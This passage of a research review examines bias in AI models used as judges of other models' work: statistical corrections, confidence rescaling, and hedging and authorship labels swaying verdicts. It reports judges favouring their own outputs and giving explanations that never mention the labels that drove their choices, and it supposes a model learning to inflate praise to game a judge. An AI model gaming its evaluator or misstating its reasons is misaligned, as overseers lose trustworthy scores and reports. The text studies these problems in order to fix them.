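Instead of correcting how the judge reads the words, a developer can let the judge give its verdicts and correct the totals afterwards. This makes sense when the developer wants to know what share of A's repairs work, and the judge passes or fails each one. The judge's sensitivity is the share of working repairs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of faulty repairs that it fails. Youden's J summarizes the two:

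J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes faulty repairs as often as working ones has a J of 0.

Suppose that 70% of each model's repairs work. The judge passes 80% of B's working repairs and 20% of its faulty ones. A's confident remarks raise both figures by ten points, to 90% and 30%. The judge therefore passes 62% of B's repairs and 72% of A's, so A looks ten points better even though the two models are equally good.

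The Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, removes this error if the developer knows the judge's error rates:

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / J

For B, this gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.6, or 70%. For A, whose repairs the judge is less likely to fail, it gives (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, also 70%. But if the developer had measured the judge only on B's work and used those figures for both models, A's result would be (0.72 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.6, or 87%, and its false lead would have grown from 10 points to 17.

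A shared Rogan-Gladen correction always divides the raw gap between two sources by J. This is right when the gap is real, because an imperfect judge makes real differences look smaller than they are. But dividing by J also enlarges a gap that comes only from the judge's errors.

The formula corrects totals, so the judge's user has to apply Bayes' rule to interpret a single verdict. After a pass, the chance that the repair works is 90% for B and 88% for A. After a fail, it is 37% for B and 25% for A.

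### What happened when a correction was shared

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how much damage a shared correction does in practice, using simulations of two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was 0.05 higher for the better model, and Fiedler varied the overall quality of the judge. All the methods did worse as J fell, and the shared correction's 95% confidence intervals missed the true gap too often even when J was moderate.

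In the other set, J was 0.3 for one model and equal or higher for the other. A judge with a J of 0.3 for both models shrinks a true gap of 5 points to 1.5, so the raw scores were already misleading. But once the two values of J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals were less reliable too.

Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed much of this bias, at the price of estimates that varied widely from sample to sample. A method called PPI++ (from "prediction-powered inference") did better. It starts from a model's own checked cases and makes a limited adjustment for the judge's verdicts on the rest:

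estimate = accuracy on checked cases + λ × (pass rate on unchecked cases − pass rate on checked cases)

If 68% of A's checked repairs work, and the judge passes 70% of the checked repairs and 72% of the unchecked ones, a λ of 0.6 gives an estimate of about 69%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate vary as little as possible. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate comes to rely on the checked cases alone. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead divides by J, even as J shrinks toward zero.

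Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The answer key showed which answers were correct, and Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors. Fiedler calculated the shared correction from Qwen's checked answers alone, as a developer might when testing a new model against a familiar one. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen was ahead.

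| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was better by 4.8 points, yet the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. Both confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, so a reader who saw only the estimates would have had no reason to doubt that Gemma 3 was worse. Fiedler calls this a sign reversal, meaning the estimate has the opposite sign from the truth. The raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4.

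No method worked well on biology. The separate corrections used twice as many checked answers as the shared one, but their interval still ran from −64 to +53 points when Mistral Large was the judge. PPI++ used the same total number of checked answers as the shared correction. It gave the right winner, but its estimate of the winner's lead was about three times too large.

The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4's was 0.18 and 0.53. These gaps were too large to be chance, so an evaluator who measured J for both models first would have had clear warning. Most of the difference was in sensitivity, as each judge passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and at least 97% of Qwen's. Since the two judges came from different companies, something about Gemma 3's answers was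 probably responsible, but Fiedler did not identify it. The study is good evidence that a judge's errors can depend on the source, but it does not provide any that confident wording is the reason.

Maths is the more worrying case in one respect, because the warning signs were weak. The differences in J between the two models were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, the correction underrated Gemma 3 by 7.3 points, and Fiedler calculates that about 5.4 of those points come from the mismatch between the two models' error rates. A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's scores gave Gemma 3 a lead of 2.5 points, close to the true lead of 2.6, but only because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts.

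Fiedler recommends that evaluators measure J for each model before sharing a correction between models. A clear difference in J is a reason not to share one, but finding no clear difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will work. These measurements require checked answers from every model, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

J may be the wrong measure to compare when language is inflated. In the example of the two repair models, A's wording made the judge more likely to accept both working and faulty repairs. J was 0.6 for both models, but the shared correction still overrated A by 17 points. Evaluators who suspect this effect should compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models, which Fiedler asks them to report in any case.

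### Testing a correction on each new source

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to test whether an existing correction suits a new model before running a full set of checks. They first fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into those of a more expensive standard, optionally allowing for features such as response length. For each new system, they score a small sample by the expensive standard and compare the results with the converted scores. If the average difference is zero, the old curve can stay in use. Otherwise, evaluators should fit a new one or stop reporting absolute scores for that system.

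This "transport" test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A curve fitted to a base system passed for a clone of that system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose true scores averaged 0.31 lower than the curve predicted.

An inflated source would be harder to detect than a deliberately unhelpful one. Suppose a developer fits the conversion to B's repairs, so that a pass counts as 90% and a fail as 37%, and then applies it to A. It predicts that 75% of A's repairs work, but only 70% do. With 100 checked repairs, the standard error of the average difference is about 3.6 points, and the test would miss the problem about two times in three. With 400, it would miss it about one time in five. The test is also limited by the quality of the standard used to check the judge. In the Chatbot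 Arena experiment, that standard was another language model, GPT-5, so the test could not reveal errors that the judge and GPT-5 shared.

A correction can also cover several kinds of error at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. It uses multicalibration, which requires the judge's confidence to match the results at every level of confidence within each of many groups of cases. The experiments grouped cases by which answer came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. Across five datasets, the worst group's error fell by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

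The method works from numerical representations of the answers, so it can correct for groups that nobody has listed. Listing groups still helped, cutting the remaining error for length by about a third. "Family" here means only whether an answer comes from a model related to the judge, so the experiments did not correct for each source separately. A developer could in principle add "answers by A" as a group, or "answers in which A says 'excellent'". But narrower groups contain fewer cases, and the paper's guarantees are weaker for rare groups. The correction also aims to match human preferences, so if people prefer confident answers, a judge that matches those preferences will favour them too.

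### Rescaling confidence in systems with several models

Systems that combine answers from several models must also decide how much weight to give each model's stated confidence. Some apply one conversion table to every model. In *ReConcile* (2023), three chatbots discuss a question and then vote, with each vote weighted by the chatbot's confidence. A stated confidence of 100% gets a weight of 1.0, 90% up to 100% gets 0.8, 80% to 90% gets 0.5, 60% to 80% gets 0.3, and anything lower gets 0.1. The table is meant to spread out confidence figures that cluster near the top of the scale.

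The gains over unadjusted weights were small. On a set of 100 commonsense questions, accuracy was 79% with the table, 78% with the raw figures and 76% with a simple majority vote. On 100 maths problems, the corresponding figures were 85%, 84% and 83%. The designers considered a learned correction but rejected it because it would have needed many checked examples, and they wanted a system that worked with only a few.

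A shared table of this kind can give even more influence to a model that inflates its confidence. If A habitually says 95% and B says 85% about answers that are equally likely to be right, their raw weights are nearly the same. The table turns them into 0.8 and 0.5, so A's vote now counts for 1.6 times as much as B's. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different table to stop overconfident models from dominating a debate. Every figure of 80% or more becomes 80%, and figures from 60% to 80% become 60%. A and B would then have equal weights, but a model that says 99% only when it is right would get no more weight than one that says 80%.

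Other systems fit a separate curve for each model. *Auto-Fill* (2026) fills in missing table values with three specialist models, whose confidence figures come from different sources: the probabilities of the words in the output, a stated percentage, and how well a program reproduces the known rows. These figures are not comparable, so the system converts each model's figures into an estimated chance of being correct. It can then choose between the models' answers or leave the cell empty. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) also reports that confidence figures are comparable across models once calibrated, and uses the difference between two models' figures to estimate which is more likely to be right on a given problem.

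### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling corrects a shifted or stretched scale, but the type of rescaling matters. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) into 75% (3 to 1). No temperature can bring a figure from above 50% to below it, so the method fails for a source that is usually wrong and always sounds sure. Gemma 3 1B, one of the models Shen tested, answered only 25.5% of the science questions correctly. The best temperature reduced its calibration error from 68.7 points to 26.2. Platt scaling, which can also shift the whole scale up or down, reduced it to 3.0.

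But Gemma 3 1B's corrected confidence was still almost useless for telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A standard measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model scored 0.516, and random guessing would give 0.5. After correction, we knew only that the model was right about a quarter of the time, whatever confidence it expressed. Accurate models can have the same weakness. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509.

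Shen proves that no strictly increasing correction can improve this. Such a correction always turns a higher stated figure into a higher corrected one, so a source's answers stay in the same order, and a judge that accepts only the most confident ones will accept the same answers as before. Corrections that merge confidence levels can lose information. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression, which fits a curve made of flat steps, reduced an average of 20 distinct levels to about 5.

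The proof applies to one source at a time. Correcting each source separately can still change the order of answers from different sources. Suppose model A gives one answer 95% confidence and model B gives another 80%, but A's answers at 95% have been right 70% of the time and B's answers at 80% have been right 85% of the time. A judge would prefer A's answer before the correction and B's after it. Corrections can therefore help a judge compare answers from different models even when they wouldn't help it rank the answers of a single model.

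Bayes' rule can also correct for a source that is consistently more confident when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, so confident words count against the answer. If a source's confidence is unrelated to its errors, as with a model that calls every repair "excellent", the ratio is exactly 1 and no correction can make its confidence informative.

The judge then needs some other kind of evidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, show how much this can add when a panel of different models votes on an answer. They corrected the panel's confidence in its final answer, rather than each model's own statements. Rescaling the share of votes reduced the average calibration error from 18.0 points to as little as 7.0, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.73. When they also used information about which models had communicated and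 which tended to fail on the same questions, the error fell to 5.6 points and the AUROC rose to 0.84. Agreement between models that have influenced each other is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, but the vote count is the same in both cases. Similarly, when A and B both say "I am confident", multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the two models' uses of the phrase are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones.

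## The case for ignoring the words and hiding the author

To correct for how each source uses words of confidence and praise, a developer needs checked cases from every source. Hiding those words from the judge avoids that work. On this view, the judge should treat A's opinion that its repair is "excellent" as noise and grade the repair without knowing that it came from A.

Praise is easy for a model to write. If a judge gives any weight to "excellent", training a model to score well with that judge may teach it to write "excellent" more often without making better repairs. Names can also bias a judge, which is why some academic journals hide authors' identities from referees. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees found the same paper more novel and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

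A developer can delete A's remarks and leave its name on the file, or do the reverse. The evidence that words mislead judges should therefore be weighed separately from the evidence that names do.

### Adding doubt to unchanged answers

The EMBER test set, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (posted in 2024, published in 2025), measures how much a judge's verdict changes when only the expressions of confidence change. It starts with 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added words of certainty or doubt to each answer, drawn from the 20 phrases of each kind that language models use most, and people checked that the results read naturally. Five judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct. They could compare it with the reference, so they did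 not need to consider how confident it sounded.

The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | No marker | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

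The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with markers, but its breakdown by dataset shows the usual fall. The combined figures for right and wrong answers for that judge appear to be swapped, and the table above reverses the swap.

The hedges also made GPT-4o reject more of the wrong answers, 88.6% instead of 82.1%, so they partly acted like a stricter pass mark. But GPT-4o also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Youden's J, which counts both kinds of error, fell from 0.75 to 0.62.

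The source that admitted doubt lost out, but the plain answer did best with every judge in the table, so a model would have gained nothing from these judges by inflating its confidence.

A second set of 823 instructions paired a right answer with a wrong one, without a reference. GPT-4o picked the right answer 93.3% of the time when neither had a marker, and 90.3% when the right answer sounded doubtful and the wrong one certain. The same change lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 52.2%, close to chance. The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare a stronger OpenAI model with a weaker one on ordinary answers, where both might be right or both wrong. It preferred the stronger model 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after they added doubt to that model's answers.

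People did much better than the AI judges. Nine paid participants in three groups judged 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% with certainty added, 87.0% with doubt added and 87.3% with no marker. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers with a reference answer can ignore a hedge. Warning the AI judges that the markers "may be deceiving" and asking them to reason step by step each reduced the effect, but neither removed it. A developer who wants a judge to ignore such words would therefore do better to delete them than to tell the judge to disregard them.

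EMBER cannot show that a source's doubts are uninformative in general, because the researchers added doubt to right and wrong answers alike. Outside the test, sources may hedge more often when they are wrong, and a judge that had learned this would understandably do badly on EMBER. Some of the added phrases were also very strong. A tenth of the expressions of doubt were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could take for a refusal to answer.

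### Equally good answers in pairs

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, later found almost no penalty for hedging in single answers. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question had a right and a wrong answer, both in assertive and hedged versions, for a total of 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini judged them, again with a reference answer.

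The results of Datta and Baitalik's 80-item pilot had resembled EMBER's. The judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. When they read the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates in all four languages and ran the full set, and the judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

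This doesn't overturn EMBER, which was in English and used other judges. The hedges here were also milder, such as "I think" and "probably", and the questions were so easy for the judge that it had little room to err. The repair does show that a penalty for awkward wording can look like a bias against doubt, and that a penalty measured with one set of phrases may not apply to another.

The bias returned when the judge compared answers in pairs. When both answers were correct and differed only in style, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and declared a tie in the other four. But when only the hedged answer was correct, the judge chose the assertive one in just two of 1,280 pairs.

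| Pair | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Datta and Baitalik conclude that assertiveness works as a tie-breaker. They add that a short factual question may just need a plain answer, and the assertive version is closer to one.

A tie-breaker can still decide a ranking. Suppose A and B each get 70% of tasks right, independently of each other. Both are right on 49% of tasks, only A on 21%, only B on 21% and neither on 9%. If a judge always picks a right answer over a wrong one, declares a tie when both are wrong, and picks A when both are right, A will win 70% of comparisons and B 21%, even though the two models are equally accurate.

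### The effect of a label on a score

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether knowing the author changes a score when the work stays the same. Judges may favour their own writing because of its style or because it is better, so the researchers chose a task with no writing in it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a prepared list of 200. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how well the ingredients depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling.

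The judges first scored all 300 selections without labels. For each judge, the researchers then found 40 pairs, one selection by the judge and one by another model, that it had scored almost equally. The judge scored every selection again with the label "your own selection" and with the label "another language model", so that half the labels were false. With three repetitions, this came to 4,800 ratings. The average scores followed the label and ignored the truth:

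| True source | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The gap between the labels ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how well the ingredients fitted together. The true source made no significant difference. All ten judges scored work higher under their own label. Six raised their scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "your own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another".

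The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, rewritten in a uniform style and scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A developer who corrected for the label by subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore get feasibility wrong.

This matters most when A or B is the judge's own model, which is common when a company uses its best model both to do the work and to check it. If neither is the judge's own model, "another language model" is true of both, and their scores should fall by roughly the same amount. These tasks also had no right answers, and Chae and colleagues leave open whether labels would have the same effect on reasoning problems with a known solution.

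### "Expert", "human" and a model's name

Labels that imply authority have similar effects. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as coming from an "expert" and the other from an "unknown source", and 44% when the labels were swapped. When Gemini 2.5 Flash compared short stories, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" shifted its choices by 22 percentage points.

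The judges had to give a reason for every choice, and they cited clarity or completeness, never the labels. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. Swapping the labels "human" and "language model" on stories moved choices by 7 to 45 points, yet the judges mentioned the author in at most 2% of their explanations. With 100 pairs for each condition, the largest shifts are too big to be chance, though the smallest could be.

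Some judges mentioned other labels more often in their explanations, but this did not make them fairer. When one factual answer was labeled as being from 1950 and the other from 2025, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations, yet swapping the dates still moved its choices by 37 points. Evaluators can't rely on a judge's explanations to reveal a name's influence, which is a practical reason to remove the name in advance.

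Author labels can sway AI judges more than they sway people. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Human readers and AI judges then chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Without labels, the 13 AI judges chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% when the labels were reversed, a difference of 34.3 points. For the 556 human readers, the difference was 13.7 points. The effect remained when GPT-4 was called "an award-winning AI".

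Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, likewise found that people and AI judges both trusted a text more when its label named a human author. But when *Label Over Logic?* asked people and three models to assess comments that contained logical fallacies, the models' ratings stayed fairly stable whatever the label, while people were more easily fooled by comments with a human label. In the tests by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, labels of all kinds shifted choices by about 18 points on factual answers and 23 on stories. Labels seem to matter less when the judge can settle the question from the work itself, as it can by finding a fallacy.

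Newer models show smaller effects on average, but not on every document. Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude". Averaged over the documents, a chatbot's name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. The effect on Claude's scores varied widely by document. Compared with its rivals' names, its own name lowered one document's score by 0.56 points and raised another's by 0.75.

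Those swings limit what a correction can do. In a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, Popov split each label's effect into a part that was the same for every text and a part that varied. The constant part made up about 63% of the variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but only 18% for Claude. Subtracting a fixed amount for each name would leave most of Claude's bias in place, whereas hiding the name would remove all of it.

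### When the report is the only evidence

The argument for ignoring a source's words is strongest when the judge can check the work, as it can with the flight reservation in the database. Giving any weight to the phrasing can then only make the score less accurate. A judge could also check the answers to the factual questions in EMBER and in Datta and Baitalik's study.

The case of the two payment repairs is different because the judge can't run the tests. Suppose, as before, that models A and B are each right 60% of the time, and that 30 of the 32 answers in which B writes "I am confident" are correct. A developer with room for 32 of B's answers would get 30 correct ones by choosing those with the phrase, but only about 19 by ignoring it. Ignoring A's words would lose fewer correct answers, since 32 of A's confident answers would include about 22 correct ones.

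Deleting words can also remove a clue to a fault. B might write that its repair is "probably fine, but I couldn't test refunds". A judge that never sees this sentence has no special reason to check refunds, and might pass the repair because nothing in the visible code looks wrong. A developer could keep B's report of what it tested and delete only "probably fine", but another program would have to separate facts from evaluations, and some statements, such as "all tests pass", are both.

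A more moderate version would therefore hide praise and general confidence but keep logs, test results and specific admissions. It would lose some information from sources like B, whose general confidence is a good guide. Whether that loss is worth it depends on how often the judge would misread the hidden words. The evidence so far suggests that this happens even when the judge has been given the right answer.

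### Corrections outside a blind judge

Another program can correct for each source separately, which a blind judge can't do. The judge scores the work alone, and the program, which has the author's identity, combines that score with the source's statements. Fiedler's separate corrections work this way, since they adjust the totals after the judge gives its verdicts.

For a single piece of work, the program could use logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability from several pieces of evidence:

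log-odds of being correct = a + b × blind score + c × phrase

Here "phrase" is 1 if the source wrote "I am confident" and 0 if it didn't. The program estimates a, b and c for each source from checked cases. The number c measures what the phrase adds to the judge's own finding. If A's phrase only reflects tidy code that the judge has already rewarded, c will be near zero, which avoids the double counting. People who would ignore the words are in effect claiming that c is close to zero for most sources, and a developer can test that claim.

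Analysis after the judging can greatly change the result, as it did in the unlabelled half of Chae and colleagues' experiment, where the judges saw no names. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then used the names to fit a statistical model in which each score depended on the judge's general leniency, which model had made the selection, the selection itself, and a possible bonus for the judge's own work. The estimated bonus was 0.003 points, or practically nothing.

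That figure leaves out two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. With them included, the bonus was 0.18, but it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed it to differ between judges. The analysis also had no outside standard of quality. It treated a selection as good if the judges in general liked it, so a developer would still need checked cases to find mistakes that all the judges shared.

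An outside correction can lower A's score because A's repairs often fail on refunds, but it also has the weakness that it can't find the fault in this repair. A judge that knew A's record could look for the fault. The program could give the judge the same hint without naming A, by telling it to check refunds especially carefully. Whether judges use such a record well is a separate question.

### Recognizing an author by style

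A blind judge may still work out who wrote something. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models answer questions about long texts and then judge pairs of unlabeled answers, one of them their own. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges tended to choose the answers they could recognize as theirs (correlation 0.63).

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. When that answer was wrong and the other was right, the change raised Mistral Small 24B's rate of correct choices from 26.8% to 33.5% and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. These gains are modest, and both judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Restyling code without changing its output had a larger effect in some cases. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 23% to 55% when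 the model compared its own faulty programs with working ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. This made matters worse. Once both answers sounded alike, the judge chose the one whose conclusion it agreed with, which was its own. Rewriting can't prevent this, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct. The remedy is to use a different judge, and Mahbub and Feng recommend not using a model to evaluate its own output.

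Popov found the same problem in current models. On AI-written texts with a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by its own family 0.34 points higher than its general leniency and the texts' quality would predict. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. The GPT and Gemini increases were larger than the average effect of putting a chatbot's name in the filename. Chae and colleagues' judges, who saw only lists of ingredients, showed no clear preference of this kind, which suggests that the prose reveals the author or matches the judge's own preferences.

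Most of this evidence concerns judges that recognize themselves, whereas a judge of A and B would have to tell two other models apart. Their outputs probably contain enough information to do so. Even from the lists of ingredients, a simple program that compared each list with the most similar ones identified which of ten models had written it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. A's habits of praise may also survive the deletion of its closing remark, such as in the comments it leaves in its code. A developer can test whether the models are still recognizable by asking the judge to guess the author of each unlabelled repair. If it guesses no better than chance, the blinding has probably worked. If it guesses well, its errors may still differ between A and B, and the outside program will need a separate correction for each.

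## The case for changing how models speak

If "90% sure" meant the same thing from every model, a judge would not need to track each model's habits or hide its wording. Some people would rather change how models speak than how judges interpret them. A developer can give all models one list of terms with fixed meanings, or ask them for numbers instead of words. These steps make clear what a model means by a statement, but they don't make the statement accurate. The developer also has to train the model so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

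Supporters of this approach also object to judges that learn each source's habits. If a judge discounts a model's strong words, and the judge's scores shape the model's training, the model may learn to use stronger ones.

### Fixed meanings for words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, uses a list of this kind. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood these terms as intended. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the report and estimate the probability its authors meant. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical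 range beside each term in the sentences.

Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to the middle of the scale. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table helped only a little. People who had it put terms in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.8 times for those without it. Printing the numbers next to each term in the sentence worked better, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%. The median reading of "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%.

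The test's wording may have caused some of the confusion over the negative terms. To get enough sentences with each term, the researchers reworded four of the originals, which produced phrases such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who lost track of the double negative would have given a high number, but that doesn't explain the trouble with "very likely".

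Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based their ranges for probability phrases on how people use them, which the IPCC had not done. They took Americans' estimates of what each phrase means and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where one began to fit better than the other. On their preferred method, "very likely" covered 75% to 100% and "likely" 40% to 75%. They then compared the new ranges and the IPCC's with British and Australian readers' interpretations of sentences from an IPCC report. Although these readers could see the IPCC's table, only 25% to 27% of their estimates fell within its ranges, while 45% to 50% fell within the new ones.

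Part of this gain comes from widening the range for "very likely" from 10 points to 25, which makes it easier for readers' estimates to fall within the range but gives readers less information. The ranges for "likely" are about equally wide in the two lists, so width does not explain the whole gain.

Ho and colleagues found a larger gain among intelligence analysts. They built a list of probability terms from the judgments of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' readings matched this list 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the official American list and 56% for the official British one. The two official lists differ on every term. For example, "very likely" means 80% to 95% in the American list and 75% to 85% in the British one, which has no term for 85% to 90%. Ho and colleagues conclude that no list suits every field and recommend building one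 for each use.

These studies tested readers, but a shared vocabulary for AI also depends on the writers. Models A and B would have to use "likely" as the list prescribes, and the judge would have to read it that way. The results suggest the simple precaution of having each source write "likely (70%)" instead of defining "likely" once in the judge's instructions. But if A is sincerely overconfident about its repairs, it can follow the list exactly and still mislead the judge.

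### A score that rewards honest confidence

A developer can discourage this kind of error by scoring each stated probability against what happened. The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a source gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose A assigns its repair a 70% chance of working.

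| A states | Penalty if the repair works | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives A the lowest expected penalty. If A believes the probability is q and states r, its expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on r, and the first is zero only when r equals q.

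The squaring is essential because without it, A would do best to exaggerate. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, A would expect to lose 0.42 by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%.

A source also gets a better Brier score if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A source that is right 70% of the time and always says "70%" has an average penalty of 0.21. If another source with the same accuracy says "90%" about half its answers and "50%" about the rest, and is right at those rates, its average penalty is 0.17.

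### Training models to pass on their confidence

Fan and colleagues built this kind of score into MASCAL, a method for training models that work in a chain. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. Each model received one reward for a correct answer and another, equal to 1 minus the Brier penalty, for accurate confidence. The first reward affected only the part of the output that solved the problem, and the second affected only the part that assessed the answer's reliability. A further training signal adjusted the confidence figure directly.

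The researchers trained the upstream model, froze it, and then trained the downstream model on its reports, including wrong or uncertain ones. In the search tasks, the upstream model answered part of a question and the downstream model completed the answer, sometimes using reports from two upstream models. In the review tasks, the upstream model answered the whole question and the downstream model decided whether to change the answer. All the models started as copies of Qwen3-8B.

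The table shows the accuracy of the final answers in per cent. The first column of results is for models that trained on the same tasks but did not pass on their confidence. For the last two columns, the researchers took the finished MASCAL system and either hid the upstream confidence figure or replaced it with a random one.

| Task | No confidence | MASCAL | Figure hidden | Figure random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
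| Search, one report | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Search, two reports | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Logic, review | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Maths, review | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

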